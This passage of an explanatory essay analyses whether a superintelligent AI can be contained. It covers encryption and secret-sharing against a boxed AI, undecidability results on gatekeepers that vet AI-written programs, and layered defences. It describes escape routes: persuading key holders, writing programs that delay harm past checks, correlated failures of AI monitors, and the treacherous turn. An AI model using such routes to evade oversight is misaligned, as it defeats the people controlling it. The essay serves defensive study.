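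- They move the key that unlocks the message off any networked computer, in case AIvan finds a stored copy.
- They put equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
- They adopt post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.
- Finally, they use a one-time pad, which shifts each letter of the message by its own random amount.

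A message encrypted with a one-time pad might read QE. If the shifts were 3 and 16, the original was NO, and if they were 10 and 16, it was GO. Every two-letter message corresponds to some pair of shifts, and all pairs are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns only the length of the message, however intelligent it is, provided that the shifts are truly random, stay secret and are never reused.

This encryption is a stronger counterexample to Rudnick's premise than the battery, because it doesn't depend on the laws of physics. A person of ordinary intelligence can encrypt a message so that no intelligence can recover it from the encrypted text alone. If nobody keeps a copy of the shifts, the limit can last as long as the AI does.

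Post-quantum encryption offers less certainty, because it relies on a problem taking too long to solve. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that theorems about computational difficulty mainly concern methods that work for every case of a problem, whereas a superintelligence might need to solve only one case, which could have a shortcut. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. Some beliefs about difficulty are also unproven. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI produced for the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems.

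Physics also limits prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, uncertainties at the scale of atoms can quickly grow large enough to affect visible motion. No amount of intelligence would remove these uncertainties, so a superintelligence could not foresee everything its guards might do. But it would need only one working plan to escape, and the same uncertainty makes the guards' own plans less reliable.

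### People as the weak point

Alice and Bob know what the message says, so AIvan could ignore the encryption and try to persuade one of them to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

If AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading any one person, it has about a 0.9% chance of getting a secret that requires any three of five holders, and a 0.001% chance if the secret requires all five. As with layers of software, these figures hold only if the failures are independent, which they would not be if a single argument could persuade everyone. The figures also leave out the possibility that a holder who refuses will raise the alarm, which would help the defenders.

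*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers this the stronger part of the report, but is unsure whether the chance can become "vanishingly small". It is more critical of the technical measures, because people have already beaten many of them. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm crossed an air gap, and anyone who can manipulate the people involved can get past a Faraday cage or encryption.

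This criticism is fair if RAND means that existing safeguards would be enough as they are. It doesn't count against the underlying limits, since getting a password by deception doesn't break the mathematics of encryption. But a safeguard includes the people who operate it, and mathematics can't prevent them from being deceived.

The essay also points out that the RAND report is mainly about protecting infrastructure from an AI that attacks it, whereas a box restrains the AI itself. Protecting the targets would help against any dangerous AI, including one a criminal deliberately released. However, people would have to protect weapons, water supplies, power plants and much else before a superintelligence appeared. This would take years, which they might not have if AI improved very quickly.

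Timing also matters because the options are much worse after an escape. In a companion paper, Vermeer looks at ways to stop a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Disrupting the internet would severely damage society and probably wouldn't stop the AI completely, because the network has many alternative routes. A specialised AI that hunted down the rogue one would be more precise, but it is still speculative and might also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution.

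## The argument that no program can sort safe systems from harmful ones

This argument is about the limits of whoever guards the AI. Unlike the arguments from agency and from superior intelligence, it doesn't depend on what the AI wants or how clever it is. Suppose the conference planner writes small programs to help with its work, and the trustees want to run all the harmless ones and none of the harmful ones. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can sort every possible program correctly. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about how much it matters for containment.

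### Turing machines and the halting problem

To prove that no procedure can do something, we need an exact definition of a procedure. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 by describing an imaginary machine. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares that can each hold one symbol. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. A table of rules then determines which symbol it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The machine stops when it enters a halting state, and its output is whatever remains on the tape.

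A Turing machine with enough tape and time can do any calculation that a modern computer can. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape, the way a laptop runs whatever program its owner installs. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every procedure that a person could follow mechanically with pen and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the idea of following a procedure mechanically is informal, but Turing machines can carry out every such procedure anyone has proposed.

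Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the Church-Turing thesis also holds for physical processes. As far as we know, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. If this is right, a superintelligence may calculate much faster than today's computers, but it cannot calculate anything a Turing machine can't, so using one as the guard would not get around the limits of Turing machines.

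Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, and one that counts upwards without a limit does not. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program would halt. Turing proved that halting is undecidable, which means that no such procedure exists:

1. Suppose there is a program D that always gives the correct answer.
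2. Write a program G that reads the code of any program and uses D to predict what that program would do with its own code as input.
3. If D predicts that the program would halt, G goes into an endless loop. If D predicts that it would run forever, G halts.
4. Now run G on its own code. If D predicts that G halts, G runs forever, and if D predicts that G runs forever, G halts. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

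People can still tell whether many particular programs halt, such as the countdown from ten. They can also confirm that any program that halts does so, by running it until it stops. But they can't confirm by waiting that a program will run forever, because one that has run for a year may stop tomorrow.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that the problem extends far beyond halting. Under Rice's theorem, any property of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, is undecidable unless every program has it or no program does.

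One of the examples in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper is a password checker, a program that accepts exactly one input. Suppose a program runs some calculation and then accepts only the word "tulip". It accepts one input if the calculation halts and none if the calculation runs forever. A perfect test for password checkers would therefore reveal whether any given calculation halts, so there can be no such test.

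Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text. For instance, a computer can tell whether a program has more than 100 lines by counting them.

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle called the busy beaver to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. Among Turing machines that have a given number of states and eventually halt, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols on a blank tape. When their paper came out in 2021, the best known five-state machine left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the maximum because the behavior of about 40 other machines was still unknown. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. No single method can find a busy beaver for every number of states, though there may be a separate method for each number.

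Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be even harder to analyse than the unsolved five-state Turing machines, because it would have vastly more states. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those machines were the hardest of many millions, whereas engineers can choose to build a program that is easy to understand.

### From halting to harm

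Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that receives data, D, about the state of the world and acts on the result. They divide containment into two tasks. A function called Harm decides whether running R on D will harm people. A second function, Control, stops the program if it will and otherwise lets it run.

They prove that no program can compute Harm in every case:

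1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
4. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts.
5. A perfect version of Harm could examine HaltHarm and so reveal whether T halts. Because this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

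In the charity's case, the harmful step might be emptying the savings account once a calculation ends, if it ever does. To know whether the savings are safe, a trustee has to know whether the calculation will end.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine and that the state of the world can include any program as input. The machine might then run HaltHarm with any T. They conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

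Alfonseca and colleagues don't conclude that every program is dangerous. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people still use their phones with justified confidence. The researchers doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but acknowledge that the theory of computation cannot settle this.

### Refusing doubtful programs

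The theorem is about complete containment, so it shows only that no procedure can stop every harmful program and also allow every harmless one.

The theorem does not rule out a guard who is willing to refuse some harmless programs, and such a guard need not refuse everything. If programs are written in a language where any instruction to move money is plainly visible, a computer can find those instructions by reading the code, and the guard can refuse every program that contains one. The guard would refuse the program that might empty the savings without having to work out whether its calculation ever ends. If the calculation runs forever, the refusal is a mistake, because the program would have done no harm, but the charity loses nothing by it.

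Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as software for scheduling trains, but they argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in the same way and still help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This may be true, but their theorem does not support it. The theorem shows that a safeguard that stops all harm must also block some harmless programs. It does not show how many, or how useful those programs would be.

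### Whether Rice's theorem covers containment

Fox questions whether containment is a property that Rice's theorem covers. Alfonseca and colleagues judge a machine by its output, and Fox agrees that containment is undecidable on that definition. But a machine can also leak a secret while it is working. It could write the secret on its tape, erase it, and then give an innocent answer. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, but another machine could give the same answer without writing the secret down.

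For this reason, Fox defines a contained machine as one that leaks nothing through its output or how it produces it. Two machines can then compute the same thing while only one is contained, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly. Fox concludes that it is still an open question whether containment is decidable.

Fox makes a similar point about intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. But if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. If intelligence depends partly on speed, it doesn't depend only on what a machine computes.

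Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but Alfonseca and colleagues' main proof relies directly on the halting problem instead. The same proof seems to work for Fox's definition. Suppose a machine runs a calculation without leaking anything and then publishes a secret. It is contained in Fox's sense only if the calculation runs forever, so a perfect test for containment would also solve the halting problem. A definition could avoid this only if it were strict enough to rule out running arbitrary calculations.

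Fox also shows that a question can be undecidable even if it takes a machine's inner workings into account, and suspects that containment is undecidable after all. Fox bases this suspicion partly on the outcome of Yudkowsky's box experiments, but those games have little to do with whether a mathematical procedure exists.

### Particular programs and proven parts

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), offers a more practical reply, that nobody has to guard against every possible program. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. We can predict exactly what this program will do, even though no method can predict what every program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

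Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs, but CSER answers that developers could build one that does not. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would choose procedures that are likely to finish and to help. Turing pointed out that a person with pencil and paper can also imitate a universal Turing machine, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

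The response claims only that mathematics does not make prediction impossible. It says complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is a sound answer to the headline claim that safe superintelligence is impossible. The distinction is harder to apply to the many agents that now write and run their own code, because their programming languages can express any calculation and developers don't know in advance which programs an agent will write. Developers can still restrict what those programs can access without predicting what each one will do.

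In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain how developers might build systems that are easier to check. They call a system aligned if a "judge", itself a program, approves every output it gives. This is closer to containment than "alignment" suggests, because the judge checks a system's outputs and not its goals. No procedure can decide for every possible AI whether it would pass. But developers can build infinitely many systems that are certain to pass by starting with a few components they have proved to be safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

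Many neural networks are a good starting point because they always halt. They have a finite number of layers, and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Developers could in principle test such a network on every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. An input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

Filtering the outputs is much easier. The judge examines each output before anyone sees it and, if it disapproves, the system gives a safe answer chosen in advance. For example, if the conference planner drafts an email that promises payment, the filter could send "A trustee will reply to you shortly" instead. Every output that anyone sees therefore passes, whatever the network computed. Filtering requires extra computing, and the answer is less useful whenever the filter replaces an output.

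This guarantee can fail once developers turn the network into an agent. An agent runs the same network repeatedly, using earlier outputs as inputs, and may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, as developers already do to limit the length of a language model's reply. This makes questions about the agent's behavior decidable, though not necessarily quick to answer. The judge also sees only one output at a time, so it could approve every step of a harmful sequence.

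Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part in practice is defining the judge. If the planner's output is a program, judging it may mean predicting whether that program will ever do harm, which is the original problem.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies this case. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly and has unlimited time. There are three rules, which the paper treats as separate problems:

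- The program must never perform a certain forbidden operation, which the paper describes as opening a safe.
- It must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has received.
- It must eventually answer every customer.

The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for programs that are allowed and one for programs that are not. Every decision must come with a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. For example, the gatekeeper can certify that a program opens the safe by giving the number of steps the program takes to open it, and anyone can check this by running the program for that many steps.

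The table shows whether evidence of this kind can confirm every violation of a rule, and every case of compliance.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for both memos | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

The result for the safe follows from Alfonseca and colleagues' construction. If a program ever breaks a prohibition, anyone who watches it long enough will see it happen. But if a program opens the safe when some calculation ends, proving that it will never open the safe requires proving that the calculation never ends, and no method can do this in every case.

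Pérez-Acle uses similar programs for the other two rules. Each relies on a calculation that might never end:

- A program finishes the calculation and then publishes which memo it has. It keeps the secret only if the calculation never ends.
- With one memo, a program publishes a zero immediately. With the other, it publishes the zero only after finishing the calculation. The reports differ, so the program leaks, only if the calculation never ends.
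- A program finishes the calculation before it answers anyone. It breaks the rule about customers only if the calculation never ends.
- For customer number *n*, a program runs the calculation for *n* steps and refuses to answer if it has ended by then. Every customer gets an answer only if the calculation never ends.

In each case, a certificate would prove that the calculation never ends. So there can be no complete rulebook for compliance with these two rules or for violations of them.

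Pérez-Acle then works out which rules evidence can confirm. A rule about visible behavior qualifies only if, for every program that satisfies it, some finite record of what the program did is enough to prove that it does, whatever it does next. A computer must also be able to list the records that count as proof. "Has opened the safe" passes this test. "Has never opened the safe" fails because the program might open it at the next step, and "answers every customer" fails because a finite record covers only some of the customers.

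People who write rules should therefore require something a program visibly does, such as recording an approval before it changes any file. The trustees could certify a program that records a trustee's approval before its first payment, because later events cannot undo that. Certification would not show that the payment was wise, so a rule that is easy to certify may leave out much of what people care about.

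### Goldbach's conjecture as a safety question

Pérez-Acle also describes a short program whose safety nobody can currently establish. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it ever finds an exception, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

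Mathematicians have found no exception to the conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every test that anyone could realistically run. Proving the program safe would also prove the conjecture, which was still open in early December 2026, when Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used a deliberately misleading version of it to test proof-checking software.

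新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes a recent AI proof of a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Examples of such numbers are 7, which is prime, and 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. The trustees could now certify a program that opens the safe only if it finds an exception to this weaker statement.

Certificates can also be very long. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, on November 20, 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for a proof checker. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never finds an exception, so a program that runs this search and opens the safe if it finds one now has a certificate too.

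The Goldbach program is an example of a harmless-looking program that nobody can classify as safe or harmful. A gatekeeper can refuse it without classifying it, because the program does nothing useful and its code contains an instruction to open the safe.

### The program that every rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle proves that adding rules can never fill all the gaps in a gatekeeper's rulebook, provided that the rulebook is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe program as safe. For any such rulebook, the proof uses a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be wrong. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

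The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates, because it contains a copy of that code and little else. In a test with four simple checkers, between 64 and 409 characters long, each matching program was about 940 characters longer than its checker. No checker certified its matching program, and no program opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

The gatekeeper could add this program to the list by hand, but the resulting rulebook would leave out another program built the same way. Every sound rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs. The result doesn't establish whether any of them would be useful. The program in the proof only searches for something that doesn't exist, so the gatekeeper loses nothing useful by refusing it.

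### The cost of time limits

Real computers don't run programs forever, and a time limit makes all three rules decidable. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can read any program's code and decide correctly within a few seconds whether to permit it. For any gatekeeper, someone can write a program that runs a copy of the gatekeeper on the program's own code. The program opens the safe if the answer is "permitted" and does nothing if the answer is "forbidden", so any answer that comes early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. So for some programs, a gatekeeper that is always right must do as much work as running them for the whole hour, to within a constant factor.

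Pérez-Acle tried this against eight gatekeepers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full time was ever right about the program written against it. Another gatekeeper, which simulated half the time, answered after 513 steps when the limit was 1,024, and the program opened the safe at step 515.

The same reasoning answers the objection that every question about real computers is decidable in principle because their memory is finite. A program with only 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A checker that is always right about such programs must also have at least roughly as much memory as they do.

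These results apply to the worst case and to gatekeepers that always classify a program as safe or harmful. A gatekeeper that is allowed to return "unknown" can be fast and never approve a harmful program.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

To reach a more positive result, Pérez-Acle first separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit. Suppose the trustees promise to run every program that only adds up hotel quotes and is written in a standard form that a computer can recognise. They must refuse any program that would touch the savings. They may run the many other harmless programs, but have not promised to.

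Let O be the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit and P the set of all permitted programs. The gatekeeper needs to admit some set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. Pérez-Acle's theorem is that a gatekeeper that always reaches a correct decision exists exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that evidence can confirm every program in A.

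In the charity's case, the gatekeeper can admit the set of standard programs for adding up quotes and refuse everything else, including the Goldbach program. A computer can recognise the standard programs from their form, and none of them touches the savings.

The proof is short, because the set of programs that a working gatekeeper admits is itself a suitable A. The theorem is useful because it makes the trade-off precise. If the trustees promise to run every harmless program, O and P are the same set, and Alfonseca and colleagues' impossibility result applies. If they promise less, a perfect gatekeeper may exist.

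Some software already works this way. Linux can let users add small programs to the core of the operating system, but only if its checker can prove them safe. In a scheme called proof-carrying code, each program must come with a proof that it is safe. Ethereum, a network for running programs that handle digital money, instead limits how much computation each transaction can use.

However, simple rules for admission can reject many programs that should be permitted. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible rule, admitting only programs with no forbidden operation anywhere, on small models of programs. It never admitted a harmful model, but the share of permitted models that it admitted fell from 71.9% for models with three states to 47.3% for models with five. For a similar rule for keeping secrets, which admitted only models that published nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An exact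 method was available for models this small, so the rules rejected permitted models because they were crude, not because the problem was undecidable. The results still suggest that simple rules become more restrictive as programs become more complex.

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to find out how often these problems arise without an adversary. Only about 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, most of them within the first few steps.

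Short tests therefore worked well. Running each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. With 16 steps, the test missed 2.9% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and with 32 steps, 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer programs would need longer tests, since no fixed length is enough for every program.

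The test for leaks, by contrast, wrongly detected a leak in up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, however long it ran. Suppose a program publishes zeros forever, one at every step if it has one memo and one at every second step if it has the other. The complete reports are the same, but after 1,000 steps one contains 1,000 zeros and the other 500, so a test that compares them finds a difference. A longer test would find one too. Pérez-Acle traced all 5,434 false positives in the longest test to programs that published the same endless series at two speeds.

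Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", which supports CSER's remark that unpredictable programs take deliberate effort to write. This is less reassuring for containment than for ordinary software, because a contained system may be trying to get past the gatekeeper. An agent could deliberately write a program that waits a million steps before doing harm, and how often it would do so can't be estimated from random programs.

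An adversary can exploit undecidability only if the gatekeeper admits programs it can't verify. A gatekeeper that requires a valid certificate may refuse many harmless programs, but it won't admit one that violates the stated rule, however clever the code. The agent would do better to find a harm that the rule doesn't mention, attack the computer that runs the gatekeeper, or persuade someone to change the rule. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the model is a specific event, not a general account of harm.

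### Haider's five constraints

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines the halting argument with four others to conclude that complete control is impossible. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Containment doesn't require full prediction. For example, the trustees don't need to predict any of the planner's payments to be sure that it will spend no more than $5,000 on its card.

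One of Haider's constraints, "incomputability", is Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, so the same replies apply. Haider adds that any effective containment strategy would have to simulate the AI in every possible situation. This is not so, because a bank can enforce a spending cap without simulating anything.

On "indeterminacy", Haider argues that facts alone cannot tell an AI what is right, and that no written code can capture all of morality. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting pedestrians and crashing into a barrier, and different moral theories recommend different choices. This makes complete containment difficult, because it requires a line between harmful and harmless actions. The disagreement matters much less for a narrow rule, since people who disagree about ethics can still agree that the planner must not empty the savings.

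"Incorrigibility" covers the risk that an AI will resist correction. Haider relies mainly on Carey's work and on Soares and colleagues' analysis of utility indifference. Both found flaws in particular designs, which is a good reason for caution, but neither proved that every design must fail.

"Unverifiability" relies on Löb's theorem, which prevents an AI from proving in general that a more powerful successor's reasoning is sound. Haider infers that no containment mechanism can be foolproof. But the theorem applies to proofs that all of a successor's reasoning is sound, while containment requires a proof only about what the container lets through.

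Haider bases the remaining point, "incompleteness", on Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there are statements the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Haider compares such statements to the command "Disobey this order", an example from Yampolskiy. An AI that obeys this command also disobeys it, and vice versa. Haider concludes that control by explicit commands is structurally flawed and that absolute containment is therefore impossible in theory.

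This is the weakest of the five arguments. Gödel's statements make sense and aren't contradictory, but the axioms are too weak to settle them. "Disobey this order" is a command that no human or machine could carry out, so we can't infer anything from it about commands that make sense. A shop owner can still lock the till even though the shop assistant couldn't obey that command, and containing an AI likewise doesn't require it to obey every sentence that someone can phrase as an order.

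Gödel's theorem is connected to containment through the halting problem. Suppose a reliable proof system could prove that every safe program is safe. To classify a program, a computer could run it while searching through all the proofs. Eventually, either the program would do harm or the search would find a proof that it never will. That would make safety decidable, which is impossible, so every reliable proof system is unable to prove the safety of some safe programs. The trustees could refuse to run those programs and still keep out every harmful one.

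## What incomplete containment can deliver

A gatekeeper that doesn't provide complete containment can still guarantee protection, but only against the harms specified in its rules. For other harms, such as a misleading email to a hotel, the charity has to rely on safeguards that work most of the time.

Engineers in other dangerous industries have the same problem, and they usually respond with defence in depth, using several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Several mediocre safeguards can together protect very well, but only under conditions that a capable AI might break.

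### Turchin's nuclear model

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) bases its design for an AI container on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant, which keep the chain reaction steady and prevent it from running away. Turchin would limit an AI's self-improvement in the same way, because an AI that cannot greatly improve itself cannot become superintelligent and break through the other safeguards. He collected more than 50 measures and arranged them in four levels.

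| Level | In a nuclear plant | Around an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Low-enriched uranium, which cannot explode like a bomb | Limited goals, acceptance of correction, no wish to keep running |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods | Alarms on attempts to change its own code, decoys, a simpler AI that watches for odd behavior |
| Isolation | A concrete building around the reactor | No internet connection, short or delayed answers, a simulated world |
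| Measures after an escape | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Antivirus signatures, a hidden off-switch in the code, a second AI sent to stop the first |

Turchin considers the second level the most important. It is meant to catch the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts working against its owners. An AI cannot hide its plans before it has decided to hide them, so an observer might be able to read that decision. The opportunity could last only a millisecond, and it exists only if the AI's reasoning is readable, which Turchin said was not true of most neural networks in 2021.

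He expects much less from the outer levels. He thinks that if people need the isolation, they have most likely failed already, and he gives isolation roughly a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The last level is weaker still because an escaped AI may gain resources as it spreads, whereas radioactive contamination thins out with distance and time.

Turchin concludes that the whole system could have a fairly high chance of containing an AI at about the human level, but might not hold a superintelligence. He therefore recommends using it to keep a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent. He guesses that an AI as capable as ten people working together could be both useful and safe, while one equal to more than 1,000 people would break most of the defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet, and neither number is based on measurement.

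### When layers fail together

To estimate the strength of his system, Turchin takes about 30 measures that people could use at the same time and assumes each fails 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 30 fail together with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty weak safeguards would then stop the AI about 96% of the time. This result depends entirely on the failures being independent.

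Suppose the charity protects its savings with a transfer limit, a program that holds unusual payments and a trustee who approves each transfer. If each fails once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001).

Now suppose that all three settings belong to one online banking account, and that once in 1,000 attempts the agent obtains the administrator's password and switches everything off. The chance of losing the savings becomes

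0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001.

This is about a thousand times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the password. A fourth safeguard on the same account would make almost no difference. Removing one of the three would raise the risk only from about 0.10% to 0.11%, but halving the chance of losing the password would halve the total. Turchin describes a similar weakness at Fukushima, where the spent fuel pools were inside the reactor building and the meltdown affected them too.

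AI systems that check other AI systems are especially likely to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. An AI checker paired with a fixed set of rules came close to the rate expected from independent failures. The test used prepared examples, with no adversary adapting to the checks, so a determined agent might do better against either pair.

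Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models.

The agent's own ability can also be a shared cause. Turchin mentions an objection from Yudkowsky, who is wary of multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, because an agent powerful enough to pass one stage may be able to pass them all. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an agent is ordinary and gets past each of three layers 1% of the time. There is a 1% chance that it is much more capable than anyone realised and gets past each layer 90% of the time. Overall, each layer fails about 1.9% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives about 7 in a million. The correct figure is

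0.99 × 0.01³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0073,

or about 0.7%, which is a thousand times higher. This is probably the best reason to accept Turchin's verdict on superintelligence. His measures could be independent against a human-level system and still all fail against a much stronger one.

### A weak layer can still be valuable

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in ability or an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. The techniques that are easy to add to current training, including training on human ratings, share almost all their weaknesses. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses, such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, are hard to adopt. Dung and Mai stress that their comparison is exploratory.

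They leave monitoring and other outside controls out of the comparison, but consider them promising as extra layers because these controls work so differently. This is a good argument for incomplete containment. Suppose training has a 10% chance of giving an agent bad goals. The developers could add a second training method that fails 5% of the time, always in cases where the first has also failed. The risk then falls to 5%. Or they could add a container that fails 30% of the time against an agent with bad goals. The container is much less reliable than the second training method, but it cuts the risk further, to 3%.

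### Failure over time

A small risk also grows if people take it often enough. If a container has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, the chance that it fails at least once in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31,

or about 31%. Over a century it is about 97%. To keep the risk over ten years below 1%, the daily chance would have to be less than about 1 in 360,000.

Turchin proposes rationing the use of the most capable systems. If each question to an AI carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% after 1,000 questions and 37% after 10,000. He suggests choosing questions that make further ones unnecessary. For example, people could ask the AI once for a simpler program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then use that program.

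Rationing works only while the risk of each question is small. Turchin thinks an extremely intelligent oracle would be unsafe to use even once. He also expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years, and companies' current use of AI is much closer to that than to rationing.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy concludes from considerations like these that people cannot control superintelligence at all. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He argues that control and safety pull against each other. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop:

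- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do the passenger good.

As the car gets more helpful down the list, the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argues that people who stay in control can give harmful orders, and that people who hand control to the AI lose it. This is a trade-off, but the middle of the list looks like a reasonable compromise. The trade-off also matters less for containment, because a speed limiter works no matter who chose the destination.

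His other argument is that control would have to last. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would take the most complex software ever written, with no bugs on the first try and none for the next hundred years or more. He repeated the comparison on the podcast The Great Simplification (September 2026), saying that a "perpetual safety machine" would have to never make a mistake, however advanced the AI became and whoever attacked it.

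Any constant chance of failure, however small, makes failure almost certain eventually. But permanent safety doesn't require software without bugs. A bug in one layer does no harm if another layer holds, and most bugs don't give the AI a way out. If the charity's accounting program prints the wrong date, the bank still enforces the card's limit.

The chance of failure doesn't have to stay constant either. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance of failure over all future time is less than 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* itself quotes Yudkowsky saying that a proof of impossibility would need to rule out, among other things, a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" as an AI repeatedly modifies itself. Yudkowsky was writing about keeping an AI's goals stable, but the same standard makes sense for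 containers, and Yampolskiy does not prove that they must fail it.

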